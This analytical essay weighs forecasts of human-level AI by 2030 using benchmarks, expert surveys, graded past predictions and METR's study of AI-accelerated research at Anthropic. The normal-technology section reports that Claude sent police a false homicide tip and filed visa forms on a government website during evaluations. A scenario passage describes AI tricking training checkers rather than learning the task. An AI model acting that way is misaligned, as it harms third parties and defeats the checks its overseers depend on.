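He made a more specific objection in November, after the mathematician Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with the company's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, called the result amazing but doubted the approach would work in other fields. Alpöge had guided the work for months, and it also relied on Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, and on mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of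 formal mathematics that hundreds of people had built over several years. Biology, business and robotics have nothing comparable. Marcus compared the proof to the chess computer Deep Blue's 1997 victory over Garry Kasparov, which led to little outside chess.

The point about human guidance is the weaker half of this argument. By Alpöge's account, which Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Claude far outpaced him near the end. The point about checking is stronger, and even Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades that superintelligence could kill everyone, accepts part of it. He expects the methods behind the proof to make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, so he and Marcus nearly agree about which tasks AI will do well. But Yudkowsky thinks AI research is one of those tasks, and if he's right, AI could use its skill at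 research to work on its weaknesses elsewhere.

François Chollet has moved further than either LeCun or Marcus. He designed the ARC-AGI tests to measure how well a system handles problems unlike any it has seen. In 2024 he said OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by five to ten years, a remark that Afifi-Sabet (2026) revisited in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*. Chollet cares about how efficiently a system learns, and ARC Prize, the foundation he co-founded, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, just as efficiently.

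The newest test, ARC-AGI-3, puts an AI agent into small turn-based games without instructions, so it has to discover both the rules and the goal by experiment. People can solve all of them. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026) give these scores:

| Model | Memory between moves | Score |
|---|---|---|
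| GPT-5.6 Sol | Notes the model chooses to keep | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Notes the model chooses to keep | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Notes the model chooses to keep | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Its earlier reasoning, with long histories compressed | 99.9% |

Astra also needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. Chollet said progress was twice as fast as he had expected and moved his forecast for AGI earlier.

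Memory accounts for a large part of the differences in scores. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored three times as high once it could keep its earlier reasoning and compress long histories. Sol had therefore seemed unable to learn partly because the test software made it forget. But memory can't explain Astra's lead over Sol in the standard set-up, where both models had the same kind of memory.

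Small systems have made similar gains. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent that scored 75.56 on the public ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard with an open-weight model on one graphics card. The agent tests guesses about a game's rules in short bursts of moves, then saves the confirmed rules, rejected guesses and any reusable scripts to files it can consult later. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning competition score on ARC-AGI-2, an older set of static visual puzzles, rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026.

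These results refute the claim that language models can only repeat what they have memorised, but they only partly answer Patel's objection about learning on the job. Frieder's agent learns as it plays, although its model's parameters stay fixed. However, a game has a handful of rules and responds at once to every move, while a new employee spends months finding out what colleagues want, often without hearing which guesses were wrong.

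If LeCun and Marcus are right, AI in 2030 will be excellent at tasks where a computer can check the answer, but still unreliable in open-ended or physical work. The writer and computer scientist Cal Newport goes further in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, saying that Anthropic and OpenAI are not able to create superintelligence at all. People who expect earlier dates can answer that sceptics have named one missing ability after another, and that AI companies have supplied several of them within a few years. That record is a good reason to doubt claims that AI will never gain a particular ability, but it doesn't show that AI will learn on the job or have sound judgement by 2030.

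### AI as a normal technology

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change society slowly even if its abilities improve rapidly. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI to electricity and the internet, so a "normal" technology can still have large effects. Like Sarma and colleagues, they distinguish the development of a new ability from its spread. They argue that each stage of the spread has its own speed limit, and that the last stage, in which organisations rearrange their work around AI, is the slowest.

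AI adoption takes longer where mistakes can do more harm. One example is a tool from the health-software company Epic, meant to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In hospitals it missed about two-thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it had partly learned to detect what doctors already suspected. Developers often discover such errors only when people use a system in practice, and even a more intelligent model would need to be tested that way.

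The steps AI hasn't sped up also limit how much faster an organisation can work. Suppose writing code takes 40% of a software project's time, and AI reduces that to nothing. The remaining 60% still takes as long as before, so the whole project goes only about 1.7 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.6). AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) notes a study in which human review similarly absorbed the gains from coding agents. To get past this limit, a company has to change how it reviews, tests and approves software, or trust AI to do these things too.

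Narayanan and Kapoor expect the transformation to take decades and set no date for it. Their argument implies that in 2030 people will use AI throughout the economy but supervise it closely wherever errors could have serious consequences, and that many jobs will consist of specifying and checking its work. They also predict that AI's ability to forecast events such as elections won't meaningfully exceed that of trained people, especially those working in teams. This prediction can be tested well before the decades are up, and a clear AI lead would count against their view.

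The argument assumes that organisations will keep AI from taking consequential actions until they have reason to trust it. That assumption looks weaker after 2026, although no event that year could refute a forecast about decades. In October, as AI Forecast Ledger noted, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide and submitted visa forms on a government website during evaluations and internal use. The company then cut its internal evaluations off from the live internet, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, but this caution came after the mistakes.

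In *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), the AI Futures Project answered the normal-technology view by pointing out that individuals adopt AI without waiting for institutions. Doctors and lawyers can open a chatbot whatever their employer's policy is. The AI companies themselves present a more serious difficulty for this view. They write their own tools, employ people who are eager to use them, and need no regulator's approval to automate an experiment. An AI company could automate its research while hospitals and courts looked much as they do today. Slow adoption elsewhere would then delay the effects on most people's work without delaying the company's lead.

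Members of the two camps narrowed their disagreement in a joint article in November 2025. They agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until strong AGI arrived, and that strong AGI arriving within a few years would not be normal. They also expected that AI would soon beat most existing benchmarks but might still fail at mundane tasks. Much of their dispute is therefore about whether strong AGI will arrive this decade, and the history of electrification can't settle that.

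### Fast AI research without rapid superintelligence

Even if AI soon automates AI research, superintelligence could still take a long time because of the bottleneck outside AI research that Tadepalli finds plausible. AI research is unusual because it happens on computers, and many experiments return a score within hours or days. Much other work offers no quick score, and some of the knowledge it requires isn't written down. An automated researcher would have to collect that knowledge from the world, and could do so only as fast as real-world events allow.

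Suppose AI needed three clinical trials to become better than any doctor at treating some disease, and each trial took 18 months and depended on the one before. A superhuman AI researcher that arrived at the end of 2027 couldn't finish the trials before the middle of 2032, however fast it thought. It could run trials for a hundred other diseases at the same time, but extra copies of it wouldn't shorten this sequence.

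However, waiting for experiments should delay new discoveries more than it delays expert-level performance, because AI doesn't have to discover new medicine to match today's best doctors. Those doctors learned from textbooks, patients and colleagues, and much of that experience survives in records that AI could study. For top-expert-dominating AI, the harder obstacle may be work whose quality is difficult to judge, such as managing people or deciding which problems matter.

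On this view, AI in 2030 might run most of an AI company's experiments and surpass every mathematician, yet remain uneven in other areas. That prediction is untested because nobody has reached that stage. Events count more strongly against doubts that AI could do research-level work at all. Yudkowsky says that a week before the Riemann hypothesis was proved, forecasters still expected a proof in 2035.

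Forecasters with early dates expect automated researchers to work on these gaps. Such researchers could invent methods that learn from less data, or build simulations that replace some experiments. Mowshowitz quotes a short version of this argument, that intelligence is partly the ability to fix the ways in which one isn't intelligent. How much that helps depends on how much of the missing information can be inferred from what people have already recorded, and nobody has measured that.

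The disagreement affects which warning signs to watch. Sarma and colleagues suggest that the assumptions behind later dates would need revision if AI substantially automated more than half of AI research. People who hold this third position already expect that, so a better test of their view would be whether an AI could quickly master a field with little data and no automatic scoring.

### Scenarios for 2030

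The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by a group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and backed by more than 30 countries, treated three paths to 2030 as plausible. Progress could slow or level off, for example because data or energy ran short. It could continue at its recent rate, or it could accelerate dramatically if AI began to speed up AI research. The report was published in February, and capability gains in the following ten months make an early plateau less likely but don't rule out a later one.

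*The future of AI*, from the think tank CFG, describes five scenarios running to 2029, which differ in how fast AI improves and whether one actor or several control it. In "Plateau", companies run out of high-quality data and models still fumble basic reasoning in 2026. That part of the scenario has already proved wrong. The scenario also says that each field needs its own automatic checker for training, and that AI often learns to trick the checker instead of mastering the task. This could still prove right in other fields. Even this scenario has an ending in which one huge training run succeeds in 2027 and progress resumes.

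In another of the scenarios, "Big AI", agents become highly capable but still need human oversight, much as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. Power still becomes concentrated in a few companies that dominate AI, and in one of the two endings even governments can no longer challenge them.

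## What surveys show and how earlier forecasts turned out

Surveyed experts mostly give later dates for human-level AI than company leaders or the AI Futures Project. Their typical answers range from 2033 to the next century, depending on who they are and the exact question. All the surveys below took place before the November revisions that Croxton reported. The table also includes Metaculus, a website that combines predictions from anyone who wants to take part.

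| Who answered | When | Question | Typical answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers (2,778 in the whole survey) | Autumn 2023 | When will HLMI be feasible? | 50% chance by 2047 |
| A second group in the same survey | Autumn 2023 | When could machines fully automate every occupation? | 50% chance by 2116 |
| 59 leaders and thinkers in AI safety and related fields | February 2026 | When could AI automate over 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy? | 50% chance by 2033 |
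| Metaculus forecasters | Early 2026 | When will AGI arrive, by the site's own criteria? | About 2033 |
| LEAP's experts | April–May 2026 | When will most of the panel agree that AGI exists? | 80% chance before 2100; if so, 2050 |
| LEAP's superforecasters | April–May 2026 | The same | 80% chance before 2100; if so, 2047 |
| 1,334 Anthropic staff | August 2026 | Will AI be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030? | 91% yes |
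| US adults | August 2026 | The same | 39% yes |

### What the expert panel expects

LEAP is the most useful of these for judging the 2030 claim because its members are varied and it defines AGI precisely. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the panel, asked members the AGI question between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The median expert's answers imply only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. Superforecasters gave the same 80% chance of AGI this century as the experts but a slightly earlier median year, which implies about a 40% chance by 2047.

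Strictly, the panellists estimated when more than half of them would agree that a system meets the definition. An unreleased system wouldn't count, and falling short in a single hard-to-automate occupation could also delay the date. The standard stays fixed, though, because systems are compared with how well professionals performed in 2025, before they had better AI to help them.

The panel also forecast a much nearer milestone, when an AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a person eight hours. The median expert gave 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the median member of the public 2037. When the survey opened, the longest tasks an AI could complete at that success rate took a person 1.5 hours. At METR's long-run doubling time of 196 days, that length would reach eight hours in August 2027, so the experts' median implies that growth would slow to about a third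 of its usual pace. Before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview, close to the 3.4 hours the median expert expected for the end of the year.

Many panellists seem to expect enormous effects from AI that falls short of this definition. They rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, where level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Experts on average gave a 35% probability to level 8 and another 35% to the two levels above it. These probabilities are well above the 20% implied for AGI by 2039, although they are averages and the 20% comes from medians. Among people who had answered the same question nine months earlier, the expected level rose by 0.20 for experts and 0.39 for superforecasters.

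The institute itself once misreported what a survey question had measured. Its launch post for the panel, *Introducing LEAP*, reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030, with AI outcompeting any software engineer and independently developing new cures for cancer. A reader pointed out that the panellists had estimated what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose the rapid scenario as the best match for events. A panellist could answer 23% and still see no chance that a majority would choose it. The institute corrected the post.

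### How wording and selection change the answers

The 2023 survey of AI researchers is now mostly of historical interest, but it remains the clearest example of how much a question's wording affects the date. Its median was 2047 for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and 2116 for full automation, a gap of 69 years. Sarma and colleagues add that different ways of asking about a single milestone can move the answer by ten to 15 years, at least twice the time left until 2030. The dates also moved quickly between surveys. The 2022 medians were 2060 for HLMI and 2164 for full automation, so in one year the HLMI date moved 13 years closer and the full automation date moved 48 years closer.

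Experts may also favour dates that are comfortably far off. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of old predictions, based on a small dataset, in which forecasters tended to put AGI 15 to 25 years ahead regardless of when they made the forecast. The researchers' forecast of 2047 was 24 years away in 2023, and LEAP's forecast of 2050 was 24 years away in 2026. Two surveys of different people can't establish a pattern, but the similarity is a reason to be cautious about both dates. By contrast, the median forecast on Metaculus moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, shortening the expected wait from about 50 years to about seven. Metaculus's criteria are easier to meet than many definitions of AGI, so its date isn't directly comparable with LEAP's.

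People who work on catastrophic risks from AI expect AGI much sooner than the LEAP panel does. In February 2026, 59 attendees of a summit on threats to humanity's survival answered a survey and agreed to let the organisers share their answers. Half of them gave median years for AGI between 2031 and 2036. Only 22% gave AGI at least an even chance by 2030, while 73% did so by 2035. The survey's definition of AGI covered manual jobs, and some respondents said they would have given earlier dates for computer work alone. The organisers invited only leaders in the field, and people who think AGI is very distant rarely choose to work on its risks. The survey is therefore a good guide to that community's views, but not to those of AI researchers in general.

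Anthropic's staff are a more extreme case. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compares them with the American public. Over half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their present work by 2030, compared with 5% of US workers. The two groups had similar views of what AI could already do and of the link between automation of their own jobs and unemployment, so they disagreed mainly about how capable AI will become.

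Some of the remaining difference may come from the method. *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (박정환, 2026), a Korean summary of the study, explains that the polling firm Morning Consult questioned 10,980 adults who had signed up to an online panel, asking half about 2027 and half about 2030. Depending on the question, between 12 and 21% answered "don't know", and the researchers excluded those answers. Staff didn't have that option, though they could skip a question. The share of adults expecting a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 also rose from 39 to 44% when the firm repeated the poll in September.

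None of this shows whose expectations are right. The staff use the strongest models every day and know things about them that outsiders don't. They also chose to work at a company that expects transformative AI, and many would profit from it. The ideal respondents would know the technology well and have no prior view of its importance, but few people learn a subject that well unless they already think it's important.

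### What experts expect about power

Surveys contain less about the second claim, that AI will concentrate power. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers a LEAP survey from May and June 2026. The median expert expected about two of the world's ten largest economies to be authoritarian in 2040, the same number as today (China and Russia). If AI progressed rapidly, the experts saw roughly a 25% chance that at least two of the other eight would also become authoritarian. This is only indirect evidence about AI, because a country can become authoritarian for many reasons. Still, the panellists who gave higher estimates argued that rapid progress would strengthen surveillance, censorship and repression.

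Other experts worry more about companies. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, surveyed 350 experts, who listed regulatory capture among their top concerns because they feared that AI companies would gain power over the governments meant to oversee them. At the February summit, 43 of the 59 respondents wanted more resources for preventing people from seizing power with AI, for example by setting up a permanent authoritarian state. Critics pointed out that widely read memos at the event had argued for this priority, but an organiser replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading them. Both surveys collected opinions about what deserves attention, and no respondent in either estimated the probability of a small group taking control.

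### The mathematics that almost nobody predicted

Forecasters have no track record on AGI, because nobody can score those forecasts until it arrives or enough predicted dates pass without it. They have a record on nearer events, and they made their largest mistakes in mathematics. Todd reports that in December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a major open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. Todd also reports that AI seems to have solved the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven, followed in November.

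The LEAP panel came closer but disagreed widely. In August and September 2025, 277 experts, including computer scientists, economists, and people from industry and think tanks, estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040 (LEAP, *Wave 2*, 2025). The median was 60%, according to the panel's first full report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). A quarter of the experts put the chance at around 81% or higher, and another quarter at 30% or lower.

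A common way to score such forecasts is to square the difference between the probability and the outcome, so that 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible score. The optimists' 81% forecast scores 0.04, the median 0.16 and the pessimists' 30% forecast 0.49. The optimists did far better, but even they probably didn't expect a solution within about a year. Assuming a constant yearly chance up to the end of 2040, the optimists gave the first year about 10%, the median expert 6% and the pessimists 2%. Most panellists presumably expected AI to get better at mathematics over time, which would make their first-year chances even lower.

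Todd had put the chance of this happening by December 2027 at 7%. He explains that he expected a larger gap between having new insights and solving hard problems with known answers, which is what benchmarks measure. That distinction was reasonable, and people still make it about other fields.

### Scores for the past 18 months

Todd compared forecasts by several groups with what happened over the 18 months to October 2026. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but were still too slow. These are some of the forecasts he checked:

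| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% at the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
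| Share of work tasks done with AI assistance | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

Todd was more bullish than most of the panel on the first two, so the typical forecast missed by even more. But he found that most forecasters, including him, correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now. People who expected fast progress in the laboratory and slow change outside it have therefore done well so far, and Narayanan and Kapoor would predict roughly that combination.

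Forecasts for 2025 alone turned out better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared the median answers from an earlier survey with results at the end of that year. On FrontierMath, the forecast was 40% and the result was 40.7%. Respondents were too low on OSWorld, a test of simple computer use (60% against 72.6%), and missed by 20 percentage points on Cybench, a cybersecurity test. They were too high on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, where they expected 88% and the best model scored 81%. So forecasters don't always underestimate AI, although most of the LEAP panel expected a lower FrontierMath score a year later.

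Todd's explanation for his mistakes fits both results. In early 2025 nobody could be sure whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the faster and slower trends, but the faster one continued. He also misjudged how scores rise on tests like these, where going from 2% to 4% can take as much improvement as going from 10% to 20%.

### How AI 2027 has held up

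The scenario *AI 2027* makes numerical predictions, and two of its authors have checked those for 2025. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the pace of each measure with the scenario's. In February they estimated that overall progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace. With more data, they raised this to about 75% in July, and Todd notes that the group's estimate was 70 to 90% by August.

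The individual predictions varied in accuracy. OpenAI's yearly revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025 rather than in June as predicted. Scores on SWE-bench Verified were predicted to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025 but reached only 74.5%. Most predictions without numbers were on pace, including the prediction that general-purpose AI agents would appear but struggle to find users.

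We can turn a pace into dates. The authors published the scenario in April 2025, and in it AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence over the course of 2027, which is 21 to 33 months later. Dividing those months by the pace gives:

| Pace compared with the scenario | Coding fully automated | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | December 2027 | Mid-2029 |
| 75% | August 2027 | December 2028 |
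| 90% | March 2027 | Spring 2028 |

At 65%, Lifland and Kokotajlo adjusted the range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030, because they expected growth in computing power and staff to slow. All these dates fall at or before the middle of 2030, but the method assumes the whole scenario stretches evenly. They could measure the ordinary progress described in the early part. In the later part, AI takes over AI research and progress accelerates, and being 75% right about 2025 is weak evidence of whether that will happen.

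The forecasters were also grading their own work, and some of their choices affected the result. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories would have given 75% in February, though they thought this was a worse measure. To their credit, they reported two figures for progress on time horizons, which was at 104% of the pace in their underlying model but only 66% of the pace in the graph they had published, which contained an error.

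### The predictions that failed

A list of well-known predictions looks much worse for the optimists. In AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website's running record of public claims about AI, five of 11 forecasts had a verdict by 4 September. Only one of the five had come true: Eliezer Yudkowsky's, in a bet with Paul Christiano, that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The four misses were:

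- Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. The number of American radiologists grew from 30,723 to 36,024 between 2014 and 2023.
- Dario Amodei predicted that AI would write 90% of code by 2025.
- Elon Musk predicted AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025.
- Sam Altman predicted that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025.

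The site's 20% success rate does not represent AI forecasts in general, because the site picks the claims that get the most attention, and bold predictions attract attention partly because they are unlikely. Forecasts with the earliest deadlines are also judged first, so claims that AI would arrive quickly accumulate among the failures while a forecast of slow progress stays open for years. For instance, Yann LeCun's prediction that human-level AI is a decade away is still pending.

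A forecast also counts as a miss whether the event came a few months late or never came. Three company leaders can therefore be among the misses even though Todd found that such leaders were only a little too optimistic. Hinton's mistake is different, and more instructive for forecasts about 2030. He predicted how well software would read scans, but his advice assumed that hospitals would need fewer radiologists, and they didn't.

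### From 18 months to 2030

The recent record is a good reason to give forecasts that human-level AI will arrive soon more weight than they had in 2024. People who thought it was decades away also tended to expect slower short-term progress than occurred. However, these errors aren't independent evidence. If one cause, such as the arrival of reasoning models, raised scores in mathematics and programming and lengthened time horizons, a forecaster who expected that cause to fade would be wrong on every measure at once, so a dozen errors might provide only slightly more information than one.

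There is also no standard correction to apply to later dates, because past errors differ so much in size. In December 2024, the researchers expected AI to take about 29 years to solve a major mathematics problem, and it took less than two. Revenue reached the superforecasters' figure for the end of 2026 about five months early. Scaling LEAP's 2050 date by the first error would imply that AGI is almost here, while scaling it by the second would barely change the date.

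Longer records of forecasts are less one-sided. In 2016, 352 AI scientists predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared their predictions with events about six years later and judged them "just right" overall. The funder Open Philanthropy found that Metaculus forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power, research publications and, to a lesser extent, economic measures. Hinton's forecast about radiologists followed much the same pattern. Benchmark scores can exceed forecasts for years without the rest of the economy doing so, and LEAP's definition of AGI requires AI to outperform skilled professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, not just on benchmarks.

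The AI Futures Project now expects a Superhuman AI Researcher during 2027 if nobody slows development. Its argument depends on this step, so the outcome should soon provide much better evidence about its forecasts. If development continues at full speed and 2027 ends without such a system, the project will have been wrong about this step, however many benchmarks it predicted correctly.

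## Whether AI is already speeding up AI research

Forecasters who expect superintelligence early and those who expect it late disagree most about how much AI already speeds up AI research, because a compounding speed-up would bring the date much closer. Suppose superintelligence needs ten more years of progress at the old pace. If AI has doubled the pace and it stays there, that progress takes five years. If the pace starts at double and then doubles again every year, it takes just over two. Forecasters with dates in 2027 or 2028 think the compounding has begun. Those with later dates mostly think that the speed-up is smaller than it looks, or that it will soon run into limits.

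### The loop and the forces against it

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the feedback loop into three steps: better models do more research work, more research work raises total research effort, and more effort produces better models. The second step weakens if researchers lack chips for experiments, and the third weakens as good ideas become harder to find.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula like Cotra's, but with slightly more weight on labour than on compute. It comes from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation:

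pace of software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Labour includes the work AI does. If a new generation of models doubles research labour while compute stays fixed, research goes about 1.46 times as fast. Whether the loop speeds up depends on how much more effort the next improvement takes. If it takes 30% more effort than the last, it arrives in 11% less time, and the loop accelerates. If it takes 60% more effort, it takes 9% more time to arrive, and the loop slows down even though AI is doing more of the research.

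### What METR found at Anthropic

The most detailed evidence comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), an article on a site that covers AI, describes how METR carried it out. Staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that METR couldn't freely use Anthropic's internal systems or its unreleased models.

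METR measured progress with AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. On Epoch AI's scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. METR found that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. This comparison assumes that every point represents the same amount of progress. If points are easier to gain near the top of the scale, some of the acceleration is an artefact of the scale.

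Other reasonable ways of analysing the same data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. To explain the difference, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look too steep, or that other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks than Anthropic does. METR's overall estimate was about twice the old pace for well-specified tasks, though it said that 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't be surprising.

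The result also depends on models that outsiders can't test. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that Anthropic's public models alone could be read as showing one jump, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise no change of pace. The unreleased models rule out that reading. Anthropic had published an estimate of roughly 1.7 with an earlier model, and adding the latest unreleased model raised it to 1.9.

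### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

A company can improve its models faster without AI's help, such as by using more chips or finding a good new training method. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change. It guessed that AI accounts for most of the current speed-up, "perhaps" 80%, but thought other causes had probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025.

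To get from these figures to the contribution of AI, take the part of the pace above 1 and multiply it by AI's share:

1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) = 1.72

That matches the 1.7 that Lifland and colleagues used in their November forecasts. Starting from METR's rounder "about twice" would give 1.8. The uncertainty in METR's inputs matters far more than this rounding:

| Measured pace | AI's part if its share is 80% | AI's part if its share is 50% |
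|---|---|---|
| 1.1 (lowest of METR's analyses) | 1.08 | 1.05 |
| 1.4 (all developers) | 1.32 | 1.20 |
| 1.9 (central estimate) | 1.72 | 1.45 |
| 2.9 (highest of METR's analyses) | 2.52 | 1.95 |

Mowshowitz reports that before the assessment, Greenblatt expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. Some results in the lower half of the table go far beyond that, while those in the top rows would hardly have surprised him.

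The 80% figure is a judgement, and outsiders can't see most of the reasons for it. Anthropic said it redacted details that "could accelerate other AI developers", and METR kept the right to disclose that the company had made redactions. Mowshowitz takes the redactions to mean that METR's real case is stronger than its public one. That may be so, but METR also says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it.

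Anthropic's interests are mixed. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that the company invited METR in while preparing to sell shares to the public, and rapid progress appeals to investors. But during the assessment, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the whole industry to improve its models more slowly.

### Anthropic's own threshold

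In its stock-market filing, Anthropic said it might soon meet its twofold threshold for dramatic acceleration. It had disclosed less in its public risk report in August, which *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares with the private version Anthropic showed METR. The company said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2", while the private version gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said a true factor above 2 seemed plausible.

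METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the mid-July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold.

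From METR's assessment and Anthropic's policy, Cotra concludes that the company has probably already passed the policy's threshold for dramatic acceleration. A central estimate of 1.9 is too close to 2 to settle that, especially as the two comparisons use different starting points. METR's baseline runs until October 2025, and if AI was already helping by then, the measured speed-up is too small. But Anthropic's policy compares the present with the company's best sustained period, which may have been faster than METR's average.

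### Acceleration without a feedback loop

Progress can speed up without AI doing any of the research, as Epoch AI's April 2026 test for acceleration illustrates. Epoch fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of its data on four capability measures, then checked how well each predicted later results. On the three measures that had accelerated, two straight lines predicted later results better than a "singularity" curve, which reaches infinity at a fixed date. Reasoning models had jumped ahead once, then improved two to three times as fast as other models.

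The fourth measure, WeirdML V2, tests whether a model can write working machine-learning code in five attempts, without outside tools. Scores rose at a steady rate throughout. Epoch suggests that companies hadn't trained their models for such conditions. It also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, too little to detect a change reliably. The three measures on which progress sped up mostly cover mathematics and programming, where companies can check answers automatically and train on the results.

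METR's baseline begins in March 2024, before the first reasoning models, so the switch to them could account for some of the 1.9. But if the switch caused a sudden jump in the middle of the baseline, it would make the earlier period look faster than it was and the recent acceleration look smaller.

Revenue growth is another misleading sign of acceleration. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold so far in 2026. But OpenAI has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold, so the combined growth rate can rise simply because Anthropic makes up more of the total.

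### Measuring how much AI helps people work

Researchers can also test the first link in Davidson's loop directly by measuring how much faster people work with AI. In its first such study, between February and June 2025, METR let experienced open-source developers choose tasks from their own projects, then randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers overestimated how much time AI saved them by about 40 percentage points.

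Starting in August 2025, METR (2026) repeated the experiment with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, but many people no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and one developer finished none of the tasks for which METR had ruled out AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged participation too.

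Among the ten developers who had been in the first study, AI cut the time per task by 18%, with an interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase. Among the new recruits, it cut the time by 4%, and the interval again included no effect. Kokotajlo based his lower bound for uplift on these figures, which are probably too low because of the missing people and tasks. Some developers also ran several AI agents at once and did other work while they waited, so METR couldn't reliably measure how long their tasks took.

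Surveys avoid these problems but rely on people's own estimates. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much faster AI made them and how much more valuable their work had become. The median answer was 3 times for speed, but only 1.4 to 2 times for value, depending on the wording. The value estimate is closer to what a forecaster needs to know, because someone can use AI to build an elaborate dashboard in an hour instead of a week, but the dashboard may hardly matter to the project.

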